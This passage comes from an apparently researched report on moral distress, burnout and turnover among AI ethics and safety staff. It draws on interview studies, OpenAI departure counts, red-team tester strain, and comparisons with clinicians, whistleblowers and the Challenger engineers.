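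Without authority or good numbers, ethics staff depended on allies. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team when it held up a launch. Dave used to find out which member of a product team had the most influence before he presented his results. Reorganisations could undo this work by moving the ally elsewhere. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out which projects earlier staff had tried. OpenAI's safety teams have also been through several reorganisations, and a team that relies on one sympathetic executive could lose its influence in the same way.

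Ethics workers also told Ali and colleagues that most product teams were agreeable, and a few described compulsory reviews in which a committee had to approve sensitive products. Siva, a director outside the ethics team, said his company was well managed and such problems rarely came up, but Ali and colleagues note that academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. They asked ten product managers whether they knew of a responsible AI team at their companies. Only one of the six who replied did.

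Some of this may be out of date. A review by Deng and colleagues of 161 papers published up to August 2025 found that since 2023 companies have created more specialist posts and made fairness tests more routine. Some now count documentation towards an employee's performance goals. The formal posts seem to have clarified who is responsible for the work, but more than 120 of the papers, including recent ones, mention that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development.

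### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

The best-known conflict in this field happened at Google, after Rakova and colleagues conducted their interviews and before Ali and colleagues conducted theirs. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, helped write a paper in 2020 that criticised large language models, including the kind Google was building. According to *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025), a manager insisted that the Google authors retract the paper or remove their names from it. Gebru left that December. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation after she set conditions for staying. Google also said the paper had overlooked relevant research. About two months later it fired Mitchell, citing its code of conduct and security concerns. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* suggests that Google may have been looking for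 a reason to fire her, but its only evidence is the timing.

Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees cited Gebru, who is Black, as evidence of the risk that people from marginalised groups take in this work. Her case cannot explain the lack of authority that Rakova and colleagues had found a year earlier, but it probably made later interviewees more cautious, and it gave them a shared example of what might happen if they spoke up. The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI could have a similar effect on safety staff interviewed in future studies.

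### The toll on individuals

Neither interview study was intended to measure mental health. A few of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees described stress from the work, and the interviewers noticed some voices change when the conversation turned to ethical tensions or accountability.

The later literature discusses burnout more explicitly. Deng and colleagues report that researchers widely name understaffing as a major cause, citing six studies. The usual explanation is that people take on work outside their own roles to keep projects going. This is ordinary overwork, which more staff would presumably relieve. Other studies in the review describe people who could not do the work to their own standard and feared it was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise. This is closer to moral distress, though a person can be ashamed of sloppy work without thinking it immoral. In *Beyond the Algorithm*,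 a dissertation based on interviews with nine AI practitioners, Malone-Gawu (2026) reports that they often had to defend work on fairness against deadlines, budgets and performance targets. They also described good intentions that weakened over time under vague policies and fast development cycles.

The most detailed accounts of distress come from software engineers in general, many of them outside AI and the big technology companies. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 of them about their ethical concerns at work. One engineer raised two concerns, with opposite results. When he reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes, the company investigated and found a data entry mistake. Several serious crane accidents had happened recently, so everybody wanted the simulations to be right.

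A client asked an engineer for insurance software that rounded down the coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people cover. The engineer, who had lost possessions in a flood himself, suggested flagging borderline cases for further checks. The client said she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, so he quit. He told Widder and colleagues that the experience gave him "a lot of anxiety and depression" and made him cynical. In later jobs he tried not to get too involved, so that he could leave more easily if somebody asked him to do something unethical.

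His second account closely fits Jameton's definition of moral distress. The same man raised both concerns, which also suggests that temperament was not the whole explanation. The crane company had its own reasons to want the truth, while the insurance client had reasons not to.

Other engineers described similar distress. One spent several weeks in bed with what he called serious depression after he raised a concern and nothing changed. Another felt like an outcast as the only person in the office who was worried. Finding colleagues with the same concerns helped, and one person who had started ethics reading groups felt "so much more grounded". Savings and family support made it easier to refuse work, while dependants or a visa tied to the job made it harder. A friendly boss could also make it harder to object.

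Widder and colleagues also sorted concerns by how much of the business they called into question, from a bug, to a feature or whole product, to the organisation's reason for existing. Broader concerns were harder to resolve. An engineer at a payday lender thought that raising his concern would have meant asking the founders to shut down. A safety researcher who wants more chips or three more weeks of tests has a narrower complaint than Coxon, who objected to the race itself. An employer could grant the researcher's request without giving up its business, so a refusal may feel more like a betrayal.

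### People who play the attacker

Red teamers pose as malicious users, try to get abusive or dangerous material out of a model, record the results and start again. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this can harm testers in ways that merely viewing such material does not, because testers take part in producing it. They did not interview testers, but drew on earlier studies and on comparisons with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators. In one of those studies, people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual-reality character they knew was not real.

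Much of the evidence about testers in these interview studies comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people in mid-2023 and interviewed 22. Most were content moderators or data labellers. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there. *AURA* found that the better people were at getting harmful output from a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. One tester preferred a ready-made list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have invented them.

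Pendse and colleagues write that red-teamers report moral injury, nightmares and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In the survey, however, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average across all 67 respondents, and sleep was between fair and good, though worse among people with more weekly exposure. Zhang and colleagues based their finding of moral injury on what people told them, not on a standard scale, and reported most symptoms for content workers as a whole. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that testers in an Anthropic study felt positive about the work. The harm is plausible for some testers, but seven interviews can't establish how often it occurs.

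Red-team testers can feel this kind of strain even if their employer doesn't neglect safety. A company could give them all the computing power and time they asked for, and they would still spend their days writing abuse. An extra month of testing could relieve Nadia, who fears that her tests will miss something, but it might make things worse for a tester who finds the material itself unbearable, because it would expose them to more of it. Pendse and colleagues suggest remedies such as debriefing sessions, varied assignments, separate accounts for testing, and the routines actors use to step out of a role, but none of these would help someone whose manager had cut the tests short.

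Testers can be strained by both the work itself and their employer's underinvestment in safety. For example, a tester may accept having to imitate a racist because they expect the company to use the results to fix the model. If the company then launches the model unchanged, the tester loses that justification. A company can also underinvest in the testers themselves by not funding counselling or giving them time to recover.

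### Why interviews cannot give rates

Interviews are good for finding out how something happens. Dave could explain why he left, and the insurance engineer could connect a particular refusal to his later detachment from work. Even a small study will probably pick up a fairly uncommon experience. If one worker in ten had such an experience and was willing to discuss it, a random sample of 25 would have a 93% chance of including at least one of them. But it would give only a rough idea of whether the true share was one in ten or one in four.

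None of these samples was random. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who declined may have included the people with the most to say about disputes. Participants knew the researchers were interested in barriers and challenges, which encourages complaints. Widder and colleagues deliberately recruited people who had ethical concerns, and warn that their results cannot show how common any concern is.

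The review by Deng and colleagues doesn't show how common these problems are among workers either. Its figure of more than 120 papers out of 161, or about 75%, is the share of papers that mention a problem, not the share of workers who experience it. Surveys can estimate the share of workers, but they have not yet done so for AI ethics or safety staff. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a survey of 421 software developers, more than half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. They were not specifically ethics or safety staff, and regret is much milder than moral injury.

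Most of this research also relies on one side's account. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work. An interviewee who blames a launch date for a manager's refusal may not know that the manager had another reason. A study of safety staff could check this by interviewing the testers, the product manager and the executive involved in the same release, and comparing their accounts with the messages they sent at the time.

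## Evidence on whether safety staff leave and whether their work suffers

Dave left his ethics programme and the insurance engineer quit his job, but only counts, not interviews, can show whether people in such positions leave more often than their colleagues. For safety staff at frontier AI companies, the only before-and-after count appears to be Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for one group at OpenAI in 2024.

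### OpenAI's losses in 2024

In August 2024, four months after he resigned from OpenAI, Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record but did not address the numbers.

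The estimate implies 14 departures, and public reports roughly support that. Goldman names 11 people who had left, including Kokotajlo and co-founder John Schulman. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* names seven who left between November 2023 and May 2024. Three people appear on both lists, so the total is 15. OpenAI had fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, so at most 13 left by choice.

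The starting figure of 30 is harder to check, because nobody has published a list of who counted. The figure excludes staff who worked on the safety of current models. Some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams at OpenAI where they could do similar work. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving, but he suspected that the others shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to artificial general intelligence and not ready for it. That is a judgement about the company and need not involve any distress.

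### Counts and retention rates since then

Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for 2025 or 2026. Infobae's *Renuncias de directivos en OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026) counted at least 14 senior people who had left OpenAI that year by early September. They included Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, who led work on AI ethics. But the count also includes operations and product staff, and three of the 14 announced their exits on one day in April, during a reorganisation that had little to do with safety. Nobody can calculate a departure rate from a count of well-known leavers without also knowing how many people could have left.

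Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) argued that the companies employ alarmingly few safety staff. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's total as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. Olson probably counted many more kinds of work than Kokotajlo did, so the difference between the 200 and Kokotajlo's 16 doesn't show that OpenAI increased its safety staff twelvefold. Headcounts can also hide turnover, since a team of 30 that loses 14 people and hires 14 stays the same size even though nearly half its members are new.

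Company-wide figures are better, though none separates out safety staff. SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to work out how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. SignalFire is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and its report promotes its own data platform. These employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. A newer analysis by the data company Zeki covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people each company hired for every one who left.

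| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

A company that is hiring quickly can have a high ratio of hires to departures even if it loses many people. Zeki puts the growth of OpenAI's research and engineering staff at about 97% a year. At 5.7 hires per departure, a staff of 100 growing that fast would lose about 21 people and hire about 118 in a year. SignalFire's figure of 67% retention over two years implies a loss of about 18% a year. Both calculations are crude, and the periods don't match, but they suggest that OpenAI ordinarily loses around a fifth of its people each year.

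High retention doesn't show that staff are content. Fortune (2025) reported that companies were holding on to elite researchers with "sky-high pay and strict noncompetes", which bar people from joining a rival for a time. Someone who is miserable about how their employer handles safety might stay for either reason, or because they think a less careful person would replace them.

### Where the leavers went

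Nobody has published a breakdown of where departing safety staff go, or any figure for moves into government. In individual cases, staff have joined another AI lab or started their own. Jan Leike went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives had founded over similar concerns (Fortune, 2024). *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still attracting alignment researchers from OpenAI in January 2026. Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, which Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) describes as aiming to build safe superintelligence without, at first, the distraction of commercial products.

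Others have left the companies but still work on AI's risks. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司* (不懂经, 2026) summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Former employees have moved into public advocacy and independent auditing, for example at a new organisation called AVERI, and some thought they could study job losses better from outside. Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, however, reports that Mrinank Sharma planned to study poetry. It also notes that turnover at big technology firms is not abnormal.

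Someone who moves from one company's safety team to another's probably still wants to do safety work. They may have lost confidence in their employer, but engineers in general make similar moves. SignalFire found that they were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Zeki found that a quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic. A safety researcher who makes the same move could be protesting, or could be attracted, like many others, to a fast-growing company with valuable shares.

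### Separating strain from other reasons to leave

To attribute departures to strain, researchers would need to follow safety staff over the same months as colleagues who do different work but have similar skill, seniority and length of service. They would also have to measure strain before anyone resigned, since people asked afterwards may give different reasons from those that led them to leave.

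The available numbers allow only a rough comparison. If the 30 people in Kokotajlo's estimate had left at OpenAI's usual rate of about 18% a year, five or six would have left in a year. About 14 left, which is far more than chance would be likely to produce if each person decided independently. But their decisions were probably linked, because a respected leader's resignation can prompt others to leave. The result also depends on who counts as safety staff. If OpenAI had 100 people working on safety in some broader sense and lost only those 14, the rate would be 14%, below the company's usual rate.

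Even if safety staff did leave unusually often, other companies' offers might be the reason. Alignment researchers are scarce and may get more offers than most of the staff counted in OpenAI's 67% retention rate, which includes recruiters and salespeople. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of aggressive poaching, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. One former DeepMind engineer described a broken psychological contract unrelated to safety, saying that colleagues who thought they were joining a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that departures from Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, had "more to do with money than otherwise".

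Owning shares can make an employee more or less likely to resign. Someone who is already rich can afford to resign on principle, while someone whose shares have not vested has a reason to wait. OpenAI's exit agreements make the 2024 figures even harder to interpret. After the company dropped its threat to vested equity that May, leaving carried less financial risk, so some of that summer's resignations may have been decided earlier and delayed. Kokotajlo had started to consider leaving before the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he now regrets having waited until April. A study limited to causes in the month before each resignation would miss a delay like his.

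Reorganisation is the hardest factor to account for. Most of the roughly 25 people still on the Superalignment team when OpenAI closed it were presumably among Kokotajlo's 30, and people often leave when their team closes. Rosie Campbell testified that about half of her team, AGI Readiness, left OpenAI when the team closed rather than take another post there, according to Sarkari Forms. Piedmont Exedra reports that the company let members look for other jobs internally, but Campbell saw none focused on the work she wanted to do. If half of the Superalignment team's last members also left, that would be 12 or 13 departures, nearly the whole loss.

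Strain or disillusionment may still have played a part. The closure may itself be the underinvestment that people objected to, in which case adjusting the figures for reorganisation would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. A better comparison would be with people from closed teams that had no safety duties. Staff on OpenAI's scientific projects, which it was folding into other departments in spring 2026, might be a suitable group. If half of them left too, closing a team would be enough to explain the losses.

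Strain can also have causes other than a company's attitude to safety. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng, on leaving Thinking Machines, said the demands of a co-founder's job were harming her health and that she would prefer a narrower role. Days later, news broke that she was rejoining OpenAI. Company records would list her only as a departure, and a survey that asked only about stress would not show that hers came from running a start-up.

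Kokotajlo's group seems to have shrunk unusually fast, but the figures don't show how much of this was due to strain, disagreement, better offers or the closure of a team. They also don't measure strain among people who stay. In Greenberg's survey, the 45% who had considered cutting back or leaving were all still working in their fields.

### How strain could change the work

Strain could damage safety work by driving out experienced people, keeping staff quiet about problems, steering them towards research that managers will accept, or reducing their working hours and concentration. It could also improve the work if people who feel responsible take more care. No study appears to have measured any of these effects among safety staff at a frontier AI company.

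The loss of experienced people is the best documented of these, though only the departures are on record, not their consequences. Goldman notes that researchers working on long-term dangers had produced some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons, so losing them could also weaken everyday safeguards. Companies also lose people who can settle disputes. Fortune reported that Mira Murati, who left OpenAI in September 2024, often had to settle disputes between its safety-minded researchers and its commercial team. At Google, Turner had tried hardest to win over Jeff Dean, who left in August 2026 to start a company.

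Small teams are the most vulnerable to resignations. xAI's safety team has two or three people, according to Mentat, so one resignation would remove at least a third of it. A departure may do little harm to the field as a whole if the person does similar work elsewhere, as Leike does. But a researcher at Anthropic can't test OpenAI's next model before release. To measure the effect of departures, somebody would have to compare the quality of a company's tests before and after them, perhaps by planting known faults in a model and recording how many the testers found.

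### Silence and safer topics

Most of the evidence about silence concerns fear of speaking up rather than faults that went unreported. Alessia Vlasceanu of the University of Manchester interviewed AI engineers who knew and cared about ethical risks but worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". She calls the result "compliance theatre", in which organisations signal a commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it. Her interviewees were AI engineers in general, so Tomek Korbak's report that former colleagues at OpenAI were afraid to raise safety concerns is closer to the subject, but it is second-hand, and OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising them.

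There is no public case in which safety staff knew of a fault, kept quiet, and the fault then did damage, which is the evidence needed to show that silence made the work worse. Such cases would be hard to find because people who keep quiet leave no record. Employees had reportedly warned executives before the Hugging Face break-in, so the problem there was a slow response rather than silence.

Fear could also weaken outside checks. The Indian Express reported that Korbak worried OpenAI would use the October firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Nobody has established whether staff now tell METR less than they used to.

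The idea that staff choose research their managers will accept has somewhat better support, but almost all of it concerns publication. Kokotajlo told Goldman there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate. Miles Brundage also gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving. Nolan describes a tougher review process at Google DeepMind that included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers and made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its rules so its teams could keep contributing to research.

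Colleagues inside a company can still use a finished paper that the company has blocked from publication, but an idea that a researcher was made to drop at the start leaves hardly any trace, and counting publications can't reveal it. One analyst used an AI model to sort the titles of 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that the share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers objected that the count had missed a separate blog where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research, and that companies publish little of their most advanced work on any subject. Asking former employees which projects they had wanted to start, and why they didn't, would be more informative.

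### Lost hours and a guess at their size

Evidence about hours and concentration comes from self-reports. In Greenberg's survey, 52% said that psychological difficulties had at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, but most respondents may never have worked at an AI company, and nobody checked their answers against their work. The operations lead of a group mental health programme has written that earlier participants' results suggest such support can add four to eight productive hours a week, or 10–20% of a 40-hour week. That estimate comes from the programme's own staff, and the participants were ambitious altruists in general, not specifically AI safety staff, who had decided they needed help.

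A writer who posted online about mental health in AI safety asked Claude Fable 5 how much productivity the field was losing to mental health difficulties. Its estimate was 6–7% of total output, with an 80% interval of about 3% to 13%. The central figure is a little over two and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The writer skimmed the model's report, found the conclusion fairly reasonable, and guessed that the true loss was larger.

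The estimate is a guess because nobody has measured how much work an affected person loses, the quantity it depends on most. Suppose that 52% of people are affected. If each loses an eighth of their output, the total loss is 6.5%, which is in the middle of the model's estimate. If each loses a quarter, the total is 13%. If people with problems were more likely to answer the survey and the true share is only 35%, a loss of an eighth each gives about 4.4%. All three results fall within the model's interval, so the interval mostly reflects how little anyone knows rather than sampling error.

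The 6–7% figure also covers the whole AI safety field, including people at nonprofits and on short fellowships, whose troubles may have nothing to do with an employer who neglects safety. It is therefore not a reliable estimate for staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, still less a measure of the effect of underinvestment.

### The same belief may cause the strain and the effort

A more basic objection, from a reader of the post, is that people in this field are anxious because they think the stakes are enormous, and the same belief leads them to change careers and work hard. Suppose the belief makes somebody work 50 hours a week instead of 40, but also causes anxiety that wastes five of those hours. An estimate of lost output would count five lost hours, although the person still works five more useful hours than they would without the belief. Comparing anxious staff with calm ones could then make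 anxiety look good for productivity, even though it wastes time.

Examples of extra effort are easy to find. Turner wrote his 25-page proposal on vacation days, and the volunteers Rakova and colleagues interviewed investigated AI products on top of their paid jobs. But extra effort doesn't always improve the work, and there is no direct evidence that safety staff who feel more responsible catch more faults. Some may check a result twice when once would do, or keep working until they are too tired to notice problems. The reader who raised the objection still agreed with most of the post's proposals for helping people, since a belief can be useful even if the anxiety that comes with it isn't.

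The objection is weaker when the strain comes from an employer's refusal. If a manager cuts testing from six weeks to nine days, a tester who thinks the stakes are high will suffer more than an indifferent one. But the manager could restore the six weeks without making the tester care less, so the company could remove that part of the strain without losing any of the tester's effort.

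## What studies of soldiers, clinicians and whistleblowers show

Thousands of soldiers and hospital staff have answered moral injury questionnaires, and Dutch researchers have compared whistleblowers with other people of similar age, sex and education. These results give a rough idea of how moral injury might affect AI safety staff, for whom there are no comparable measurements. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they are better evidence that moral injury and poor health occur together than of which came first.

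### Health

*Occupational moral injury and mental health* (Williamson, Stevelink and Greenberg, 2018) pooled 13 studies of potentially morally injurious events at work, with 6,373 participants. Most were soldiers or veterans. The others were police officers who had killed or seriously injured someone, journalists who covered the 2011 terror attack in Norway, teachers in violent parts of El Salvador, and veterinarians. The events were most strongly linked to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and this link was about as strong in civilian jobs as in military ones.

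A later analysis, *Moral injury and mental health among health-care workers during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), pooled 33 studies of health workers only, with 31,849 participants from 13 countries. The links it found between moral injury and PTSD, anxiety, depression, burnout and suicidal thoughts were somewhat stronger than those in the earlier analysis.

| Group | Problem | Correlation | Share of variance |
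|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly soldiers and veterans | PTSD | 0.30 | 9% |
| Soldiers and veterans | Depression | 0.23 | 5% |
| American soldiers and veterans | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour | 0.14 | 2% |
| Health workers in the pandemic | Each of the five problems | 0.30 to 0.41 | 9% to 17% |

A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, so at 0.30, differences in what people went through account for about 9% of the differences in their PTSD symptoms. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people with above-average exposure have above-average symptoms, compared with about 40 of every 100 with below-average exposure. The difference is real but too small for a manager to predict which employee will become ill.

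Some of the correlation may come from the questionnaires. Several of the studies that Williamson and colleagues pooled used scales with items that combine whether something happened and whether it still troubles the person, so people already distressed will tend to score high. *Moral injury and mental health* (2021), which pooled 50 samples, found stronger links when researchers measured only the outcomes of moral injury, such as shame and lost trust, but those outcomes closely resemble symptoms of PTSD and depression. Among Swedish veterans in *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, scores on the Moral Injury Outcome Scale and a PTSD scale correlated at 0.71, which suggests that the two overlap a good deal.

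The few studies that followed people over time suggest that moral injury and mental illness can each contribute to the other. Croak, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Moral injury in healthcare workers*, describe one in which health workers with an earlier diagnosis of depression went on to have higher moral injury scores over six months. *Research Gaps and Recommendations to Guide Research on Assessment, Prevention, and Treatment* cites another in which other symptoms eased over several months while rates of moral injury stayed the same. Follow-up rarely lasted longer than six months, so it is hard to say how long moral injury persists.

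Studies of betrayal by leaders, the experience closest to the complaint of underinvestment, have had mixed results. Williamson and colleagues describe a military study in which betrayal was more strongly linked to anxiety than people's own transgressions were. Croak and colleagues report that health workers in England who felt unsupported, and so betrayed, by managers and colleagues had poorer mental health. But *Moral injury, perceived burdensomeness, thwarted belongingness, and suicidal ideation* found no link between betrayal and current suicidal thoughts in American combat veterans, though the veterans' own wrongdoing appeared to be a useful predictor. McNally similarly found that animal care workers who had broken their own moral code more often had moral injury. None of these studies randomly assigned people to good or bad treatment by an employer, so none can prove that betrayal caused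 the harm.

Estimates of how common moral injury is need particular caution. Croak and colleagues cite a pooled figure of 45% for health workers during the pandemic, but point out that researchers often count people as morally injured if they report a single event that violated their values. Many of those people may have been distressed only briefly.

### Leaving the job

Clinicians with more moral distress are more likely to think about quitting. In *Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians*, 34 of 183 dietitians were considering leaving. Their median distress score was 120 out of a possible 432, compared with 62 for the rest. After adjusting for workplace, experience and education, the researchers estimated that each extra point raised the odds of considering leaving by 1.6%. Over the 58 points between the two medians, that multiplies the odds by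 about 2.5.

*Adaptation and validation of the Brazilian version* tested a moral distress questionnaire on clinicians in Brazil and also asked whether they had ever left a post, or considered leaving one, because of moral distress. Those who had done neither averaged 66 points, those who had considered leaving averaged about 120, and those who had left averaged 127. The similarity of the last two scores suggests that distress may affect whether people consider leaving more than whether they then leave. But the question mentioned moral distress, which would have made distressed people more likely to answer yes.

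The source of the distress may matter too. *Correlates of turnover intention among nursing staff in the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a study of 79 intensive care nurses in Romania. Those who intended to leave differed from the others in distress about the hospital system, but not in distress about patients or their own team. The difference was barely statistically significant. If it is real, it somewhat supports the idea that AI safety staff would leave over their company's decisions more readily than over the frightening nature of the work.

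Doctors seem less inclined than nurses to leave their jobs. According to *Secondary Traumatic Stress and Moral Injury in Maternity Care Providers*, a study of 329 hospital staff found that, among those with high moral distress, 49% of nurses and 28% of doctors had left or considered leaving a job. These figures don't separate those who left from those who only considered it.

These studies rely on what people say about planning to leave or remember about having left, and many people who consider leaving never do. Surveys of current staff can also miss the people worst affected. Croak and colleagues report that clinicians with more years of experience have less moral injury, but they suspect that some of those it harmed had already left the profession. A company that surveyed only its current safety staff could wrongly conclude that people get used to the job.

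### Errors and withdrawal

The evidence on work quality is mostly indirect. Mental disorders were the most common reason for sickness absence in Britain's health service in 2024, and low staffing is associated with higher patient mortality. Croak and colleagues therefore reason that moral injury could endanger patients by driving staff off work or out of the profession. Each step is plausible, but the evidence for each comes from a different group of people. Croak and colleagues list patient safety among the outcomes that need longer studies.

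There is a little more evidence on withdrawal, in which people stay in a job but pull back from it. *Secondary Traumatic Stress and Moral Injury in Maternity Care Providers* cites a survey of 144 labour and delivery nurses, in which those with PTSD were more likely to consider calling in sick or asking for another assignment. In interviews that Croak and colleagues summarise, some nurses said they had lost their sense of being a nurse. A safety researcher who asked to move to product work would be withdrawing in a similar way, and the company's headcount figures would not include the reason. None of this evidence can be used to estimate how many faults a safety team might miss.

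### Whistleblowers

Studies of whistleblowers had long reported very high rates of distress without comparing them with rates in other groups. In *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers*, van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues (2018) surveyed 27 Dutch people who had reported misconduct outside their organisation, for instance to an inspectorate or a journalist. They compared each whistleblower with five people from a national panel, matched on sex, age, education, living with a partner and having children at home.

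| Group | Severe mental health problems |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | 44.4% |
| Matched controls | 7.4% |
| People with work disabilities | 34.0% |
| Cancer patients | 23.8% |
| Physically healthy people | 4.0% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the whistleblowers and the controls, even with only 27 whistleblowers. The whistleblowers' rate is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 63%. After adjustment for age, employment and other differences, the whistleblowers did not differ significantly from the cancer patients.

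The study found that 85% of participants had severe symptoms on at least one of five scales, which covered anxiety, depression, distrust, agoraphobia and sleep. Many people in the general population would too, because the scales define "severe" as the worst fifth of that population. If the five problems were unrelated, 67% of ordinary people would qualify on at least one scale. The problems tend to occur together, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 20%.

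Recruitment probably exaggerated the difference. All 27 had been in touch with a whistleblowers' expert group or a government advice service, and people who cope well may never contact either. Nobody measured their health before they reported. The consequences of reporting could also explain much of their distress, since more than 80% said whistleblowing had been very bad for their work and income. A comparison with employees who saw misconduct and said nothing would help separate the effect of knowing about it from that of being punished for reporting it. Those who reported before 2012 were no healthier than those who reported later, which suggests that the problems last.

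### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. In January 1985 he inspected the boosters from what was then the coldest shuttle launch and found that hot gas had blown past the rubber rings that sealed their joints. That summer he sent managers a memo warning of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, and shuttle flights continued.

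On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, he and his colleagues told NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's executives at first agreed. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), an NPR report, describes how they changed their minds. NASA officials pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, and that the engineers could not prove the seals would fail. Lawrence Mulloy of NASA asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's executives took NASA off the line to confer, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then approved the launch. Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters caused a delay, and its $800 million contract was due for renewal. Mulloy later testified that he did not think he was applying pressure and that he always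 probed the basis of a contractor's recommendation.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people aboard died. The Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012) says Boisjoly could not bear to watch. In New Hampshire Public Radio's *Remembering Roger Boisjoly*, he recalls being with colleagues, one of whom turned to him after a minute and said, "We made it!" Three weeks later, he told an NPR reporter that he was so torn up inside he could hardly talk about it.

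Boisjoly's troubles at work came later, after he gave the presidential commission his memos and contradicted his managers' testimony. He writes in *Post-Disaster Treatment* that from mid-March the company cut him off from NASA and from most of the joint redesign, while telling him how important he was to it. In May a senior executive rebuked him for airing the company's dirty laundry, but also told the engineers to keep telling the truth. By July he could no longer stand what he calls a hostile environment, and he went on sick leave and then on long-term disability at 60% of his salary. This is his own account, though the commission's chairman was visibly upset when he heard about the engineers' new assignments.

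Boisjoly suffered from severe headaches, depression and sleeplessness. According to the New York Times obituary, excerpted in Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly*, he also yelled at his daughters and skipped church to avoid people. McDonough (2021), in *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger*, reports that he took medical leave for treatment of PTSD. His lawsuits against Thiokol and NASA failed. A therapist advised him to speak out more, and he gave over 300 lectures, many on ethics. He told his wife he was meant to do this.

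By 1987 he felt angry rather than guilty, and said he had no regrets because "we were talking to the people who had the power to stop that launch". In 2003 he still wanted NASA abolished. His colleague Bob Ebeling, who had argued on the same call, blamed himself for 30 years and believed that God had picked a loser for the job. Brian Russell, a manager who had also objected, regrets not speaking up when the executives came back on the line and said Thiokol was ready to launch. NASA's launch director did not know before the launch that the engineers had objected.

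All three men opposed the launch and were overruled, but they came to blame different people, which is consistent with the 2009 model by Litz and colleagues. None is known to have called his experience moral injury, and Shay had not yet published the idea in 1986. Boisjoly was in tears before anyone isolated him, so the deaths and the overruled warning must have hurt him regardless of what the company did next. But by his own account he stopped working because of how Thiokol treated him, and that treatment was avoidable.

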